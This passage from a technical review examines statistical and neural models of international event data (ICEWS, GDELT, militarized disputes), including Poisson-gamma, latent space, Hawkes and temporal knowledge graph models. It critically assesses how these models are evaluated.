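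The 2016 test was better designed. Schein and colleagues built six tensors from each of the two archives, one for each year from 2004 to 2008 and one for 1995 to 2000. They trained on all but the last three months of each tensor, then held the communities, topics and core table fixed. They estimated the regime strengths for the last three months from part of the data and predicted the rest. The hidden part was either the dealings of the 15 most active countries or everything else. They scored each model by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the hidden counts, which ranks models in the same order as the average log score.

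The new model was compared with the 2015 model and two versions of a model that puts each country in exactly one community. When the busy countries were hidden, the new model was clearly best overall, and the 2015 model beat it in only one of the twelve experiments. When the quieter part was hidden, the new model and the 2015 model were indistinguishable, and both beat the single-community models. This suggests that allowing communities to overlap improves predictions of the hidden data.

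The comparison with the 2015 model may slightly favor the new one. To keep the number of estimated quantities equal, the researchers limited the older model to about 24 components in the one-year ICEWS tests, compared with 50 in the original study. They also based the numbers of communities and topics on an analysis of ICEWS data for 1995 to 2000. Those data were one of the twelve test sets, and the analysis included their last three months.

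Both studies tested how well the models fill in missing data, not how well they forecast. The 2016 test months came after the training months, but the model was given part of each one before predicting the rest. Neither model could forecast without an extra assumption, because neither has a rule for how active a component or regime will be in a month for which it has no data.

### A rule for the next period

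Schein, Zhou and Wallach (2017), in *Poisson-Gamma Dynamical Systems*, supplied such a rule. They dropped the distinction between action types and counted all events for each pair of countries. Each pair's expected count is again a sum over components, but now the strength θ of each component depends on the strengths of all components in the previous period:

expected θ(k,t) = sum over l of π(k,l) × θ(l,t−1).

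The weight π(k,l) is the share of component l's strength that passes to component k. Suppose a war component has a strength of 4 and a talks component has a strength of 1. If 10% of the war's strength passes to talks, 30% of the talks' strength passes to the war, and the rest stays where it is, the expected strengths in the next period are 3.9 and 1.1. The actual strengths follow gamma distributions with these means. In GP-DPFA, an earlier model and the main rival, each component evolves separately, so strength can't pass from the war component to the talks component.

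The researchers ran two tests in which they hid all the data for certain periods. In the smoothing test, the model received data from before and after each hidden period. In the forecasting test, it predicted the last two periods from earlier ones. For GDELT, they used daily counts, with a separate dataset for each year from 2001 to 2005. For ICEWS, they used three-day counts, with three datasets of three years each. The table compares the new model with a linear dynamical system, a standard model for continuous measurements, on the 1,000 busiest pairs.

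| Average absolute error | New model | Linear dynamical system |
|---|---|---|
| GDELT, smoothing | 9.37 | 10.10 |
| GDELT, forecasting | 7.00 | 7.05 |
| ICEWS, smoothing | 2.87 | 3.10 |
| ICEWS, forecasting | 1.79 | 1.97 |

The new model's advantage in forecasting GDELT is under 1%. Across the study's five datasets, three of which are collections of text, it had the lowest absolute error on five of ten tasks and the lowest relative error on seven. Relative error divides each error by the true count plus one.

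Forecasting produced smaller errors than smoothing even though it is the harder task, possibly because the forecasts covered a quiet time of year. With 365 daily periods in a year, the last two are 30 and 31 December, and the last two ICEWS periods also fall in the final week of the year, when there is little diplomacy. The researchers repeated the experiment with four different sets of hidden periods, but the last two periods were the same each time. The forecasting scores therefore measure accuracy over a few quiet holiday periods and are little evidence of how well the model forecasts crises.

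These results are now about a decade old, and other researchers have extended the model. *Deep Poisson gamma dynamical systems* (2018) stacks several layers of hidden components and uses the same two archives. *Poisson-Gamma Dynamical Systems with Time-varying Transition Dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the data into six periods and lets the weights π change from one period to the next. It also reports ICEWS results for the two older models.

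| Average absolute error on ICEWS | Smoothing | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Separate components (GP-DPFA) | 0.259 | 0.176 |
| Fixed weights between components | 0.215 | 0.185 |
| Changing weights, three versions | 0.214 to 0.215 | 0.167 to 0.169 |

Adding fixed weights to the separate components reduced the smoothing error by 17% but increased the forecasting error by 5%, so choosing a model by its smoothing score alone would have led to worse forecasts. Letting the weights change barely affected smoothing and gave the best forecasts. But the best version beat GP-DPFA by only 0.009, no more than the spread reported for its own score, and the forecasts again covered only the last two periods. The comparison also has no persistence baseline, so it doesn't show whether any of these models predicts better than repeating the latest counts.

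### Positions that move and rules that move

Latent space models replace communities with positions. In Loyal and Chen (2021), *An Eigenmodel for Dynamic Multilayer Networks*, each quad class is a layer of the network, and two countries have a link in a layer if they had at least one such event that month. The direction of events is ignored. The log-odds of a link between countries i and j in layer k are

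δ(i,k,t) + δ(j,k,t) + λ(k,1) × x(i,1,t) × x(j,1,t) + λ(k,2) × x(i,2,t) × x(j,2,t).

The δ terms measure sociality, or how active a country is in that layer whoever the partner. The x terms are the two coordinates of each country's position. If the weights λ are positive, countries that lie in the same direction from the centre are more likely to have a link, and the effect grows as they move outward. Each month's positions and socialities equal the previous month's plus a random step. (Jian and colleagues let positions move in continuous time instead.)

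All four layers share the same positions but can weight the coordinates differently. Suppose Arvia is at (1, 2), Boria at (0.5, 1), and their socialities sum to −2.5. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6 in verbal cooperation, the log-odds are −1.1 and the probability of a link is 25%. With weights of 0.8 and 1.0 in material conflict and the same socialities, the probability is about 48%.

Loyal and Chen fitted the model to ICEWS data on the 100 most active countries from 2009 through 2016. The positions roughly reproduced a map of the world, with Eastern Europe, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East in different corners. The weights were larger for the two conflict layers than for the two cooperation layers, so a country's region explains more about whom it clashes with than whom it works with. This seems plausible because distant governments can meet easily but rarely fight.

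There is little evidence that the model predicts well. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a linked pair scores higher than an unlinked one, was 0.90, but it was measured on the data used to fit the model. In a separate test, Loyal and Chen held out 20% of the pairs, but only in simulated data that followed the model's assumptions.

A high AUC on fitted data can also be misleading. In one set of simulations in *Tensor State Space-based Dynamic Multilayer Network Modeling*, an older Bayesian model had an AUC of 0.823, while the model that generated the data had an AUC of 0.757. But the older model's estimates of the true log-odds had more than twice the squared error of the generating model's estimates.

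That study's own model reverses Loyal and Chen's approach by keeping each country's four traits fixed and letting the rules for how the traits interact change from month to month. The model resembles the 2016 Tucker model with fixed communities and a changing core table. Each month's rules depend on the previous month's rules in all four layers, so a change in verbal conflict can carry over to material conflict. The log-odds also include a constant for each directed pair in each layer to represent how often that pair usually interacts.

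The researchers fitted the model to 95 months of ICEWS data on 30 countries and predicted the next month, presumably December 2016. This is a real forecast and also tests the Loyal and Chen model on unseen ICEWS data.

| AUC for the next month | Tensor state-space model | Loyal and Chen | Hoff's regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal cooperation | 0.847 | 0.797 | 0.746 |
| Material cooperation | 0.897 | 0.902 | 0.794 |
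| Verbal conflict | 0.884 | 0.867 | 0.787 |
| Material conflict | 0.860 | 0.857 | 0.771 |

The new model's clearest lead is in verbal cooperation, where the best rival, the older Bayesian model, scored 0.807. The researchers tuned the rivals for the best possible predictive AUC, which if anything favours the rivals. But Loyal and Chen's model was designed for networks without direction and Hoff's for continuous data, so neither was tested on the kind of data it was built for. With only 870 directed pairs in one test month, the gap of 0.003 in material conflict means very little.

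The constants for each pair may matter more than the moving rules. The data include events between the United States and Russia in most months, while many pairs of smaller countries hardly ever have any. Ranking pairs by how often they had interacted over the previous 95 months would probably score well without any hidden traits. The study reports neither such a forecast nor a persistence baseline, so it is unclear how much the network part of the model adds.

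### Checking the results against known history

In most of these studies, the researchers also argue that their model captures something real because its hidden traits match famous events. Loyal and Chen say they validate their model this way, using the Arab Spring, the American-led intervention in Iraq and the Crimea crisis. In their results, Libya's sociality in material conflict jumps during the civil war of 2011, and Iraq's rises before and during the intervention of 2014. The Crimea crisis doesn't appear in Russia's or Ukraine's sociality. Loyal and Chen explain that it was a regional conflict and find it instead in the two countries' positions, which move outward in the same direction. Their explanation is reasonable, but each country has several series to check, so an event missing from one can turn up in another.

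In the tensor study, the researchers named three of the four traits after crises in Libya, Egypt, Ukraine, Iraq and Syria. They also found jumps in the rules for verbal cooperation in month 26, which they date to March 2011 and link to the intervention in Libya, and in month 62, which they date to February 2014 and link to Crimea. The dates can't both be right, because months 26 and 62 are exactly three years apart. If month 1 is January 2009, as the researchers state, month 26 is February 2011. The link to Libya still holds, because the uprising there began in February, but a match that fits either month isn't a demanding test.

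The fullest example is Chen and Volfovsky (2023), *Identifying World Events in Dynamic International Relations Data Using a Latent Space Model*. They used ICEWS records of official visits among 18 large economies in the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. Their model gives each country separate tendencies to make and to host visits, both of which change over time, and separate positions as visitor and host. It also includes the previous quarter's GDP for both countries in each pair. The AUC was 0.88 for estimation and 0.77 for prediction.

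Chen and Volfovsky compare the results with events that were not in the data. Japan's tendency to make visits fell sharply in the second quarter of 2011, after the Fukushima disaster. Every country except France and the United States also became less likely to visit Japan, and Chen and Volfovsky connect the French visits with the two countries' cooperation on nuclear power. They link India's growing diplomacy from mid-2014 to Narendra Modi's election, and Switzerland's popularity in late 2008 to the financial crisis. They also relate patterns in the results to terrorism and the Olympics.

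With a list that long, some matches will occur by chance. Suppose a country has ten notable events at random times in 40 quarters, and a researcher accepts any event within one quarter of a shift as its explanation. A shift at a random date then has a probability of

1 − (1 − 3/40)¹⁰ = 0.54

of finding an explanation. Three random shifts would all find one about 16% of the time. Among 18 countries, the chance that at least one country has a perfect record of three out of three is about 95%. A researcher who picks a country for a case study after seeing the results could easily pick that one. These numbers are invented, and the real chance rate could be higher or lower, but Chen and Volfovsky don't estimate it.

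Some of the dates also match events only loosely. Chen and Volfovsky connect a steady rise in Japan's visits from the second quarter of 2012 with Shinzo Abe's return to power, but Abe did not become prime minister again until that December. The model could produce this gap because it assumes that a country's tendencies change smoothly, with a prior correlation of exp(−0.1 × 2²), or 0.67, between values two quarters apart. A sudden change at the end of 2012 would therefore begin to show in the estimates for the middle of the year.

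The same problem affects reading these curves as early warnings. In Loyal and Chen's results, Ukraine's position starts to move in the second half of 2013, before Russia annexed Crimea. But the estimate for each month uses all 96 months, including those after the annexation. Testing whether the model would have given a warning would require refitting it with only the data available in, say, October 2013.

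A more basic reason to expect matches is that event archives come from news reports, so a burst of records nearly always has a news story behind it. In the 2015 study, Schein and colleagues looked for components concentrated in a few weeks. The most concentrated one in GDELT for 2011 and 2012 involved Ecuador, Britain and Sweden in June 2012. When they searched the web for the three names and the month, the top result was a Wikipedia page about Julian Assange, who had taken refuge in Ecuador's London embassy. This method generally worked for components they didn't recognise. Searching this way is good for exploring an archive and could expose a component produced by a coding error. But finding the story doesn't show that the model would predict anything, or even that a simple chart of daily counts would have missed the burst.

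News coverage also affects what the hidden traits mean. The dynamic model of Schein and colleagues, fitted to GDELT data for 2003, has one component for the invasion of Iraq and another centred on Israel and the Palestinians, and most other components tend to lead back to these two. The researchers interpret this as the media covering events such as the Six-Party Talks briefly and then returning to the two continuing stories. The weights π may therefore describe how editors' attention moves, regardless of what governments were doing.

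A pattern is stronger evidence if it appears in two archives. Schein and colleagues found very similar regional components in GDELT and ICEWS, including one for Central Asia, although the two datasets covered different years. The archives share many news reports, but different software codes the events in each, so a coding quirk in one archive is unlikely to explain the similarity.

To test a model properly against history, researchers would have to list the events, the countries and the largest time gap that counts as a match before fitting it. The list could come from the separately compiled ICEWS record of crises by country and month. They could then move the event dates at random a few thousand times and count how often the matches were as good as those with the real dates. Repeating the procedure with raw monthly counts would show whether the hidden traits locate crises any better than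 the counts do.

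## Models of the exact times of events

Weekly or monthly counts lose the order of events, so some models use the list of dated events as their data. They estimate the intensity of each dyad (pair of countries), which is its rate of events at a given moment. In most of these models past events change the intensity, but in the most recent one it changes because countries move around the model's map.

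### The likelihood of a list of dates

An intensity of 0.1 events a day means about three events a month. In a Poisson process the intensity can vary over time, but one event doesn't make the next more or less likely. If λ(t) is the intensity between day 0 and day T, the log-likelihood of a list of events is

(sum over the events of log λ at the time of each event) − (integral of λ(t) from 0 to T).

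The sum is larger if the intensity was high when events happened. The integral is the expected total number of events under the model, so it penalises a high intensity at times when nothing happened. For a network, researchers add up the results for all dyads.

Arvia and Boria had four hostile events in the 61 days of March and April, counting both directions. A constant intensity of 4/61, or 0.066 a day, gives a log-likelihood of −14.9. An intensity of 0.4 a day in the first week of March and 0.02 a day afterwards gives −10.5, because three of the four events fell in that week. The second intensity was chosen after seeing the dates, so a fair comparison needs later events.

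The log-likelihood also depends on the unit of time. Measuring in years instead of days multiplies every intensity by 365 and adds 5.9 to the score for each event. Scores can therefore be positive, and they are useful only for comparing models on the same events. If one model scores 0.1 higher per event than another, it assigned about 10% more probability to a typical event.

### How past events change the next one

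Fritz and colleagues built their correction for false events on a relational event model. In this kind of model, the rate of events depends on past events and, according to *Introduction to Relational Event Modelling* (2026), on outside information.

Brandes, Lerner and Snijders (2009), in *Networks Evolving Step by Step*, applied the idea to political events with a two-part model. The first part gives the rate of events of any kind, and the second gives the tone of an event, given that it happens. They reported results for tone, measured as the Goldstein score divided by ten.

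Their model summarises the past in two running totals for each directed dyad, one for cooperation and one for hostility. The total for hostility by country i toward country j is

sum over past hostile acts of severity × (ln 2 ÷ H) × 2^(−age ÷ H).

H is a half-life, so if H is 30 days, an attack counts half as much after 30 days and a quarter as much after 60. The expected tone of the next act from a to b is a weighted sum of statistics built from these totals, including how a has treated b, how b has treated a, and how both have dealt with third parties.

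The data came from the Kansas Event Data System (KEDS), a program that coded news reports under the older WEIS scheme. The table shows how actors tended to behave in four conflict regions. "Unclear" means the estimate was not significant at the 5% level.

| | Levant | Balkans | Gulf | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 699 | 325 | 202 | 429 |
| Events | 171,000 | 78,000 | 304,000 | 20,000 |
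| Toward those who were hostile to them | hostile | hostile | hostile | hostile |
| Toward those who cooperated with them | unclear | unclear | cooperative | unclear |
| Toward friends of friends | cooperative | cooperative | cooperative | cooperative |
| Toward friends of enemies | unclear | hostile | hostile | unclear |
| Toward enemies of friends | unclear | hostile | hostile | unclear |
| Toward enemies of enemies | hostile | cooperative | cooperative | hostile |

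Actors retaliated in all four regions but clearly rewarded cooperation in only one. The rule that an enemy's enemy is a friend held in the Gulf and the Balkans but not in the other two regions. One explanation is that a region may contain more than two hostile camps, in which case two enemies of the same actor can easily be enemies of each other. The results were similar with half-lives of one, seven, 30 and 180 days.

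These effects are statistically clear partly because the datasets are so large. In the Gulf data, the coefficients that apply to a hostile act by the target add up to −0.090, against −0.101 for the sender's own past hostility, so the target's hostility mattered almost as much as the sender's own. But a single act has little effect. If Boria carried out an attack on Arvia yesterday that scored −10, the worst possible score, the expected score of Arvia's next act toward Boria would fall by only about 0.02 points. About fifty such attacks would lower it by one point. That many attacks are plausible in a war, but the model wouldn't help forecast the reply to a first attack. Brandes and colleagues report no test on later events.

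Lerner, Bussmann and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Frequency and Type of Interaction in Event Networks*, developed the model further and showed why separating rate from tone matters. They used the Gulf data for states only, which covered 168 actors and more than 217,000 events from April 1979 to March 1999.

Suppose two allies have ten dealings a year, of which 10% are hostile, and two countries that are not allied have two dealings a year, of which 30% are hostile. The allies have one hostile event a year and the other pair has 0.6. A model of hostile events alone would make alliances appear to cause conflict, although a smaller share of the allies' dealings is hostile. Lerner and colleagues found a pattern like this in simple comparisons. Allies were consistently more cooperative when they interacted, whichever control variables the model included. The apparent link between alliances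 and more frequent interaction shrank or reversed once the model included network effects and other facts about the countries.

The split also helps explain an odd result from Maoz and colleagues (2007), who found that enemies of enemies were more likely both to form alliances and to have militarised disputes. In the Gulf data, such countries interacted more often, but tended to cooperate when they did.

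Early warning, though, depends on the number of hostile events, which is the event rate multiplied by the hostile share. A government deciding where to send observers can't ignore the allies in the example just because 90% of their dealings are friendly.

### Events that trigger other events

A Hawkes process describes bursts more directly. Each event raises the intensity for a while, and the effect then fades:

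λ(t) = μ + sum over past events of α × β × e^(−β × age).

Here μ is the background intensity, α is the average number of further events that one event triggers directly, and 1/β is the average delay. Suppose Boria's background intensity of threats toward Arvia is 0.01 a day, each threat by Arvia triggers 0.5 replies, and the average delay is seven days. Two days after Arvia's first threat, Boria's intensity is

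0.01 + 0.5 × (1/7) × e^(−2/7) = 0.064,

more than six times the background level. A month after that threat, its effect has almost gone. If α reaches 1 in a process that excites only itself, each event triggers at least one more on average, and the number of events can grow without limit.

In *The Multivariate Community Hawkes Model for Dependent Relational Events in Continuous-time Networks*, Soliman, Zhao and colleagues (2022) sorted countries into groups and allowed six kinds of triggering, so that the model could describe how third countries join in. They fitted this model, called MULCH, to the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which lists threats, displays and uses of force by one state toward another. Their version of the dataset has 5,117 incidents among 147 states.

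Suppose Arvia and Dovia are in one group, Boria and Estia are in another, and Arvia has just threatened Boria. The table shows the kinds of events the threat could trigger and the largest α that the researchers estimated for each kind between any two groups.

| Next event | Name in the model | Largest α, about |
|---|---|---|
| Arvia threatens Boria again | self excitation | 0.9 |
| Boria threatens Arvia | reciprocal excitation | 0.7 |
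| Dovia threatens Boria | allied continuation | 0.04 |
| Arvia threatens Estia | turn continuation | 0.03 |
| Boria threatens Dovia | generalized reciprocity | 0.0005 |
| Estia threatens Arvia | allied reciprocity | 0.0005 |

The numbers for third countries are small, but they apply to each country separately. In a group of 20 allies, one attack at an α of 0.04 would trigger 19 × 0.04, or 0.76, attacks by the other members, which is close to the largest reciprocal effect.

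Triggering in this model still isn't evidence of influence. The high value for allied continuation comes from a group of almost entirely NATO members, and matches NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 and the intervention in Libya in 2011. The allies had agreed on these campaigns, so one member's airstrike didn't provoke another's. But a Hawkes process with a constant background rate can account for a burst only as triggering by earlier events. Soliman and colleagues call their case study exploratory.

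### Tests on later disputes

Soliman and colleagues fitted several models to the earlier incidents and scored them on the last 1,078. Huang, Soliman and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test in *A Mutually Exciting Latent Space Hawkes Process Model for Continuous-time Networks*, using a slightly different version of the data with 145 states. In their own model, LSH, the background intensity depends on fixed latent positions and on how active each country is as a sender and a target. The table gives the average log-likelihood per later incident.

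| Model | Past incidents that raise a country's intensity toward a target | Soliman and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIP | its own acts toward the target | −3.67 | −3.63 |
| BHM | all acts between the same two groups, equally | −5.33 | −4.97 |
| DLS | the target's acts toward it | −5.52 | −4.52 |
| MULCH | all six kinds above | −3.53 | not tested |
| LSH | its own acts and the target's | not tested | −3.38 |

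The results show that a country's own recent acts matter a lot. CHIP, in which only those acts can trigger an event, easily beats DLS, which leaves them out. Many disputes are one-sided. The data contain 588 incidents by Israel toward Lebanon and 28 in the other direction, and a model in which acts can trigger only replies can't reproduce that. When Huang and colleagues simulated disputes from DLS, they got about 413,000 incidents instead of 5,088, even after adjusting the model to make it more stable.

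In LSH, each incident triggered an average of 0.77 further incidents in the same direction and 0.13 in the opposite direction. These add up to 0.9, so under the model about nine in ten incidents are consequences of earlier ones between the same two countries.

Third countries add less. MULCH scores 0.14 higher than CHIP per incident, which means it gave a typical incident about 15% more probability. Part of that gain comes from replies and from a more flexible rate of fading, which CHIP lacks, so third countries must contribute less than 15%, or at least their contribution can't be separated from these other changes. Zhu and Barucca (2025), in *Parsimonious Hawkes Processes for temporal networks modelling*, put Israel and Pakistan, which are very active, in groups of their own and raised MULCH's score from −3.53 to −3.51, or about 2% more probability per incident.

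Some of these scores are probably too high. Huang and colleagues chose the number of dimensions or groups that gave each model its best score on the test incidents, and Soliman and colleagues also used the test measure to choose the number of groups. Neither study included a simple forecast based on how often each pair had clashed before.

The models' ranking also depends on what is being predicted. Soliman and colleagues used the same models to predict which pairs would have at least one incident in a short window. DLS had the worst log-likelihood of the four models they tested on disputes, but it had the best AUC on this task, at 0.981 against 0.968 for MULCH. The log-likelihood counts every incident in a long clash, while the AUC counts the pair once per window. A government that wants to know which countries will have a dispute might therefore prefer DLS, despite its absurd simulations.

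None of the models reproduced how disputes spread among several countries. Soliman and colleagues counted 36 patterns of three incidents among two or three states within a month and compared the counts with those in simulated data. MULCH's counts were off by 92% on average and CHIP's by 91%, but MULCH's average error on phone calls among 70 people was 16.5%. Most of the patterns in the dispute data come from a few large conflicts in 1999 and 2000, so the researchers suggest that a model may need parameters that change abruptly to capture them.

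A Hawkes process would also be difficult to apply to ICEWS because ICEWS dates events only by day. ICEWS18, a widely used extract for January to October 2018, has an average of 1,541 events per date, according to *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026). The older Gulf data have the same limitation. For 10 August 1990, they list an American warning to Iraq, an American military action against it and an Iraqi verbal attack on the United States, but not the order in which these happened. Brandes and colleagues let an event depend only on earlier days, which avoids inventing an order but misses any reply made on the same day.

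### Countries moving on a map

Jian and colleagues leave out triggering altogether. In their model, from September 2026, the intensity of cooperation between countries i and j is

log λ(i,j,t) = β(i) + β(j) − d(i,j,t)²,

where β is a country's activity and d is the distance between the two countries on a flat map at time t. Activity stays constant, while positions change. Given the positions, each pair follows its own Poisson process.

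The unit of time is the whole 28-year period from 1995 to 2022. If two countries have activities of 3 and 2.5 and stay at a distance of 1, the expected number of events between them in that period is e^(5.5 − 1²), or about 90. The number is about 26 at a distance of 1.5 and about 245 at a distance of zero. The activities of a pair therefore set its maximum rate, and distance lowers the rate below that maximum.

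To limit how a country's position can change over time, Jian and colleagues build each coordinate from ten smooth curves called B-splines, so a country's path depends on only 20 numbers. Two penalties keep the path smooth. One grows with the square of the country's speed and discourages long paths, and the other grows with the square of its acceleration and discourages sharp turns. A third, weak penalty keeps the 20 numbers from becoming very large. The researchers choose the strength of the two smoothness penalties with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances fit against the effective number of parameters.

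This smoothness limits how much the model can learn from exact dates. Ten cubic splines with equally spaced joints divide the 28 years into seven four-year pieces. Such a curve can describe a long realignment but not a summit or a two-week crisis. Since the fitted intensity should barely change within a typical month, a Poisson model of monthly counts with the same curves would give nearly the same estimates. The smoothness also means that the lack of hours in ICEWS hardly matters to this model.

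The map also needs a fixed centre and orientation, because the likelihood depends only on the distances between countries on the map. Sliding, turning or flipping the whole map doesn't change any prediction, so it could otherwise rotate from year to year. Jian and colleagues fix the United States at the centre and keep China on the horizontal axis. The map can then still be flipped, but this doesn't affect any result.

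The fitting procedure alternates between adjusting the paths, using random batches of country pairs, and setting the activities so that each country's expected number of events equals its actual number. It can get stuck in a poor solution, so it starts from two static maps, one for each half of the period, joined by straight lines.

### Why activity and distance can be told apart

A pair of countries might have many events because the two are close together or because both are very active. With only three countries, it would be impossible to tell which, since raising every country's activity and enlarging the triangle between them by the right amount would leave all the rates unchanged.

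With more countries, this trick doesn't work on a flat map. Suppose four countries are at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, so the squared distances are 1 along the sides and 2 along the diagonals. If every activity rises by 0.5, each squared distance has to rise by 1 to keep the rates the same, giving 2 along the sides and 3 along the diagonals. But on a flat map, four sides with a squared length of 2 form a rhombus, whose squared diagonals always add up to 8, not the required 6. So no arrangement of the four countries on a flat map can offset the change in activity.

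Jian and colleagues prove a general version for seven or more countries. If two sets of activities and positions give identical rates, at most four activities can differ. If any do differ, the countries whose activities are the same must lie on a straight line. With 60 economies, the activities are therefore unique unless at least 56 of them lie on one line at every moment. When the activities are unique, so are the distances. The paths are then also unique, apart from mirror images, as long as the two anchor countries never meet and the countries never all fall on one line.

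The proof assumes that the model is correct, including its assumption that each country's activity is constant over time. If news coverage of Ukraine suddenly doubles, its recorded cooperation with every partner may double too. Because Ukraine's activity is fixed, the model can fit this increase only by moving Ukraine closer to the others. At a distance of 1.5, doubling the rate requires reducing the distance to about 1.25. Ukraine has the longest path of all 60 economies, at 7.01, followed by Iraq at 5.57 and Poland at 4.92. Some of this movement may reflect news coverage instead of changes in foreign policy.

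Path lengths also depend on the frame. The United States has a length of zero only because the researchers pinned it down, and if they had pinned Ukraine instead, Ukraine's would be zero. A change in American relations with everyone would appear as movement by the other countries. (Jian and colleagues also say that Bangladesh moved as far as Ukraine, Iraq and Poland but more smoothly. It isn't among their ten longest paths, so its length can't be more than about 4.)

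Ward (2026), in *Continuous Latent Space Representations of Networks from Event Data*, describes the aim as estimating latent political alignment, which may be too strong a reading of the map. CAMEO counts consultations as cooperation, and rivals consult each other too, especially during a crisis. A safer reading is that closeness reflects frequent reported dealings, after allowing for how active each country is.

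### The test on ICEWS

To test the model, Jian and colleagues held out what they describe as the final month of cooperative events among the 60 economies. They fitted each model to the other 4,198,928 events and kept every country at its last estimated position. They compared their model with four others. The first, by Rastelli and Corneli (2023), moves countries along straight segments and has one activity level for all countries. The second also has one activity level but uses smooth paths. The third gives each country its own activity level but has no map, and the fourth fits an independent curve to each pair of countries.

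| Model | KS, fitted data | KS, held-out data | Log-likelihood, held-out data | Count error, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight segments, one activity level | 0.728 | 0.888 | 316,000 | 124.7 |
| Separate curve for each pair | 0.687 | 0.706 | 703,000 | 188.9 |
| Smooth paths, one activity level | 0.436 | 0.454 | 652,000 | 114.4 |
| Separate activities, no map | 0.312 | 0.362 | 700,000 | 87.8 |
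| Full model | 0.244 | 0.278 | 725,000 | 79.4 |

The full model is best on every measure. It scores about 0.27 higher per held-out event than the model without a map, which means it gave a typical event about 31% more probability. Its error on counts is only 10% lower, even though the model without a map leaves out which countries prefer to deal with each other and any change since 1995. How active each country is seems to account for most of the accuracy in predicting counts.

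The researchers also tried letting each country continue at its last estimated speed and direction. This didn't help the full model in this test. Its count error rose from 79.4 to 84.9, its log-likelihood fell to 715,000 and its KS statistic rose to 0.295. The same method gave the separate curves a count error of about 819,000, because extending a steep curve on a logarithmic scale makes the rate grow exponentially. In the researchers' simulations, extending the motion slightly improved the count forecasts when the true paths were straight lines and made them worse when the paths curved.

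The held-out block seems too large for a single month. It contains 93,773 events, about 7.5 times the average of roughly 12,500 for the fitted months. It is also about twice the average monthly total for the whole archive. ICEWS has about 17 million events of all types among all actors, or roughly 51,000 a month, and ICEWS18 has about 47,000 a month. One month of cooperation among only 60 economies should produce fewer events than that. The supplement explains how the scores treat the two directions of each pair, but it does not account for this number. The block may have covered several months, or the count may include some events more than once.

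The answer affects how to read the scores. If the final month was this busy, a forecast of the usual monthly number of events would be more than 80,000 too low, and the count error would mostly reflect a surge that no model could have foreseen. If the block covered seven or eight months, the test was harder than described and the good result is more impressive. A table of monthly totals would show which is true.

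The count error is also hard to interpret, because Jian and colleagues don't say how they average it over pairs. It is probably the root mean squared error. The held-out events average about 26 per directed pair, so if it were the mean absolute error, forecasting zero for every pair would score about 26 and beat every model in the table. With squared errors, a few busy pairs, such as the United States and China, could determine how the models rank.

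The most important comparison missing from the test is with a smoothed version of each pair's count from the month before, such as the pair's average over the last six months. This steadier forecast might well beat the full model. The closest model tested is the separate curves, which also describe each pair individually. They have the second-best log-likelihood even though they use ten unpenalised parameters per pair, or 17,700 in total against 1,230 for the full model, and are least reliable at the end of the data, where the forecast starts. The test also has only one held-out block, and it covers only cooperation, so it provides no evidence about forecasting threats or attacks.

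Finally, a KS statistic of 0.278 is far from the ideal of zero. On the data used for fitting, the full model scored 0.244 for ICEWS, but 0.022 or less in simulations where its assumptions were true. Some of the misfit may come from zero gaps between records that share a date, and some probably comes from real bursts, since one meeting often leads to another within days. Jian and colleagues say their method could be extended to Hawkes processes. The map would then describe slow changes, while triggering would describe the bursts. To test whether this improves forecasts, they would need to compare the two versions over many start dates and decide how to treat events that share a date.

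## Ranking tests on temporal knowledge graphs

Jian and colleagues' model gives every pair of countries a rate of events. Models of temporal knowledge graphs are usually given the narrower ranking test described earlier, in which they rank the possible objects for a given subject, action and future date. Each test record also supplies a second query with the subject missing ("Who will threaten Boria on 17 April?"), as *xERTE* (2020) explains. Most studies report the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) or Hits@10.

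### Three extracts from ICEWS

Most studies use three extracts from the archive. ICEWS14 covers 2014 and has 90,730 records of 230 action types among 7,128 entities. ICEWS18 covers January to October 2018 and has 468,558 records of 256 types among 23,033 entities. ICEWS05-15 covers 2005 to 2015, with 251 action types and about 10,500 entities.

Researchers split each extract by date, using roughly the first 80% for training, the next 10% for choosing settings (validation) and the last 10% for testing. The three periods follow one another without overlap, as *TimeTraveler* (2021) specifies, so the test is a true forecast. In ICEWS14, training covers January to October, validation covers November and testing covers December. But researchers have tried dozens of models on the same December, so some of the apparent progress may come from designs that happen to suit that month.

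Countries would make up less than 3% of the entities in ICEWS14 and less than 1% in ICEWS18 even if every country appeared in both. The other entities include politicians, ministries, rebel groups and categories such as a country's police. *CountTRuCoLa* gives an example query from ICEWS14 in which the model has to predict whom "Alexis T." will consult, and the answer is "Evangelos V." These are evidently the Greek politicians Alexis Tsipras and Evangelos Venizelos, so a correct answer isn't evidence that the model can forecast relations between countries. Countries probably account for a larger share of the records than of the entities, but the usual scores combine queries about countries with all the others.

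### How a graph model ranks the candidates

RE-NET and RE-GCN, two widely used neural models, represent each entity by a vector, a list of numbers that plays much the same role as a latent position. Models like RE-GCN update these vectors one day at a time.

It first treats the day's records as a graph. For each entity i, it collects the vectors h of the entities that i dealt with that day and combines them with i's own:

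message(i) = σ[W₀ h(i) + sum over actions r and partners j of W(r) h(j) ÷ n(i,r)].

n(i,r) is the number of partners i had for action r, so the model averages over them. Each action type has its own table of weights W(r), so aid from Cordia changes Arvia's vector differently than a threat would. The function σ is a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Repeating the calculation adds information from the partners' partners.

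The model then mixes the message with the entity's vector from the day before:

new h(i) = (1 − z) × old h(i) + z × message(i).

The model learns to set z, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly new events replace old ones. It does this for each of the last few days and then scores the candidates.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. Arvia's is (1, 0.5), Boria's is (1, 1), Cordia's is (0.2, 1), and the weights for threats are (2, 1). A simple scoring rule multiplies the subject's, the action's and the candidate's numbers in each position and adds the products. As the target of a threat by Arvia, Boria scores 1 × 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 2.5, and Cordia scores 0.9. Boria's probability is therefore e^2.5 ÷ (e^2.5 + e^0.9), or 83%. This rule gives the same score to a threat by Boria toward Arvia, so it can't represent one-sided threats. Many models use a small neural network instead.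 During training, the model adjusts all its weights and starting vectors to raise the probability of the objects that actually occurred.

For each subject and action, such as Arvia's threats, RE-NET keeps a running summary and updates it each day with the average of that day's target vectors. It doesn't update every entity from the whole graph.

### How a rule-based model ranks them

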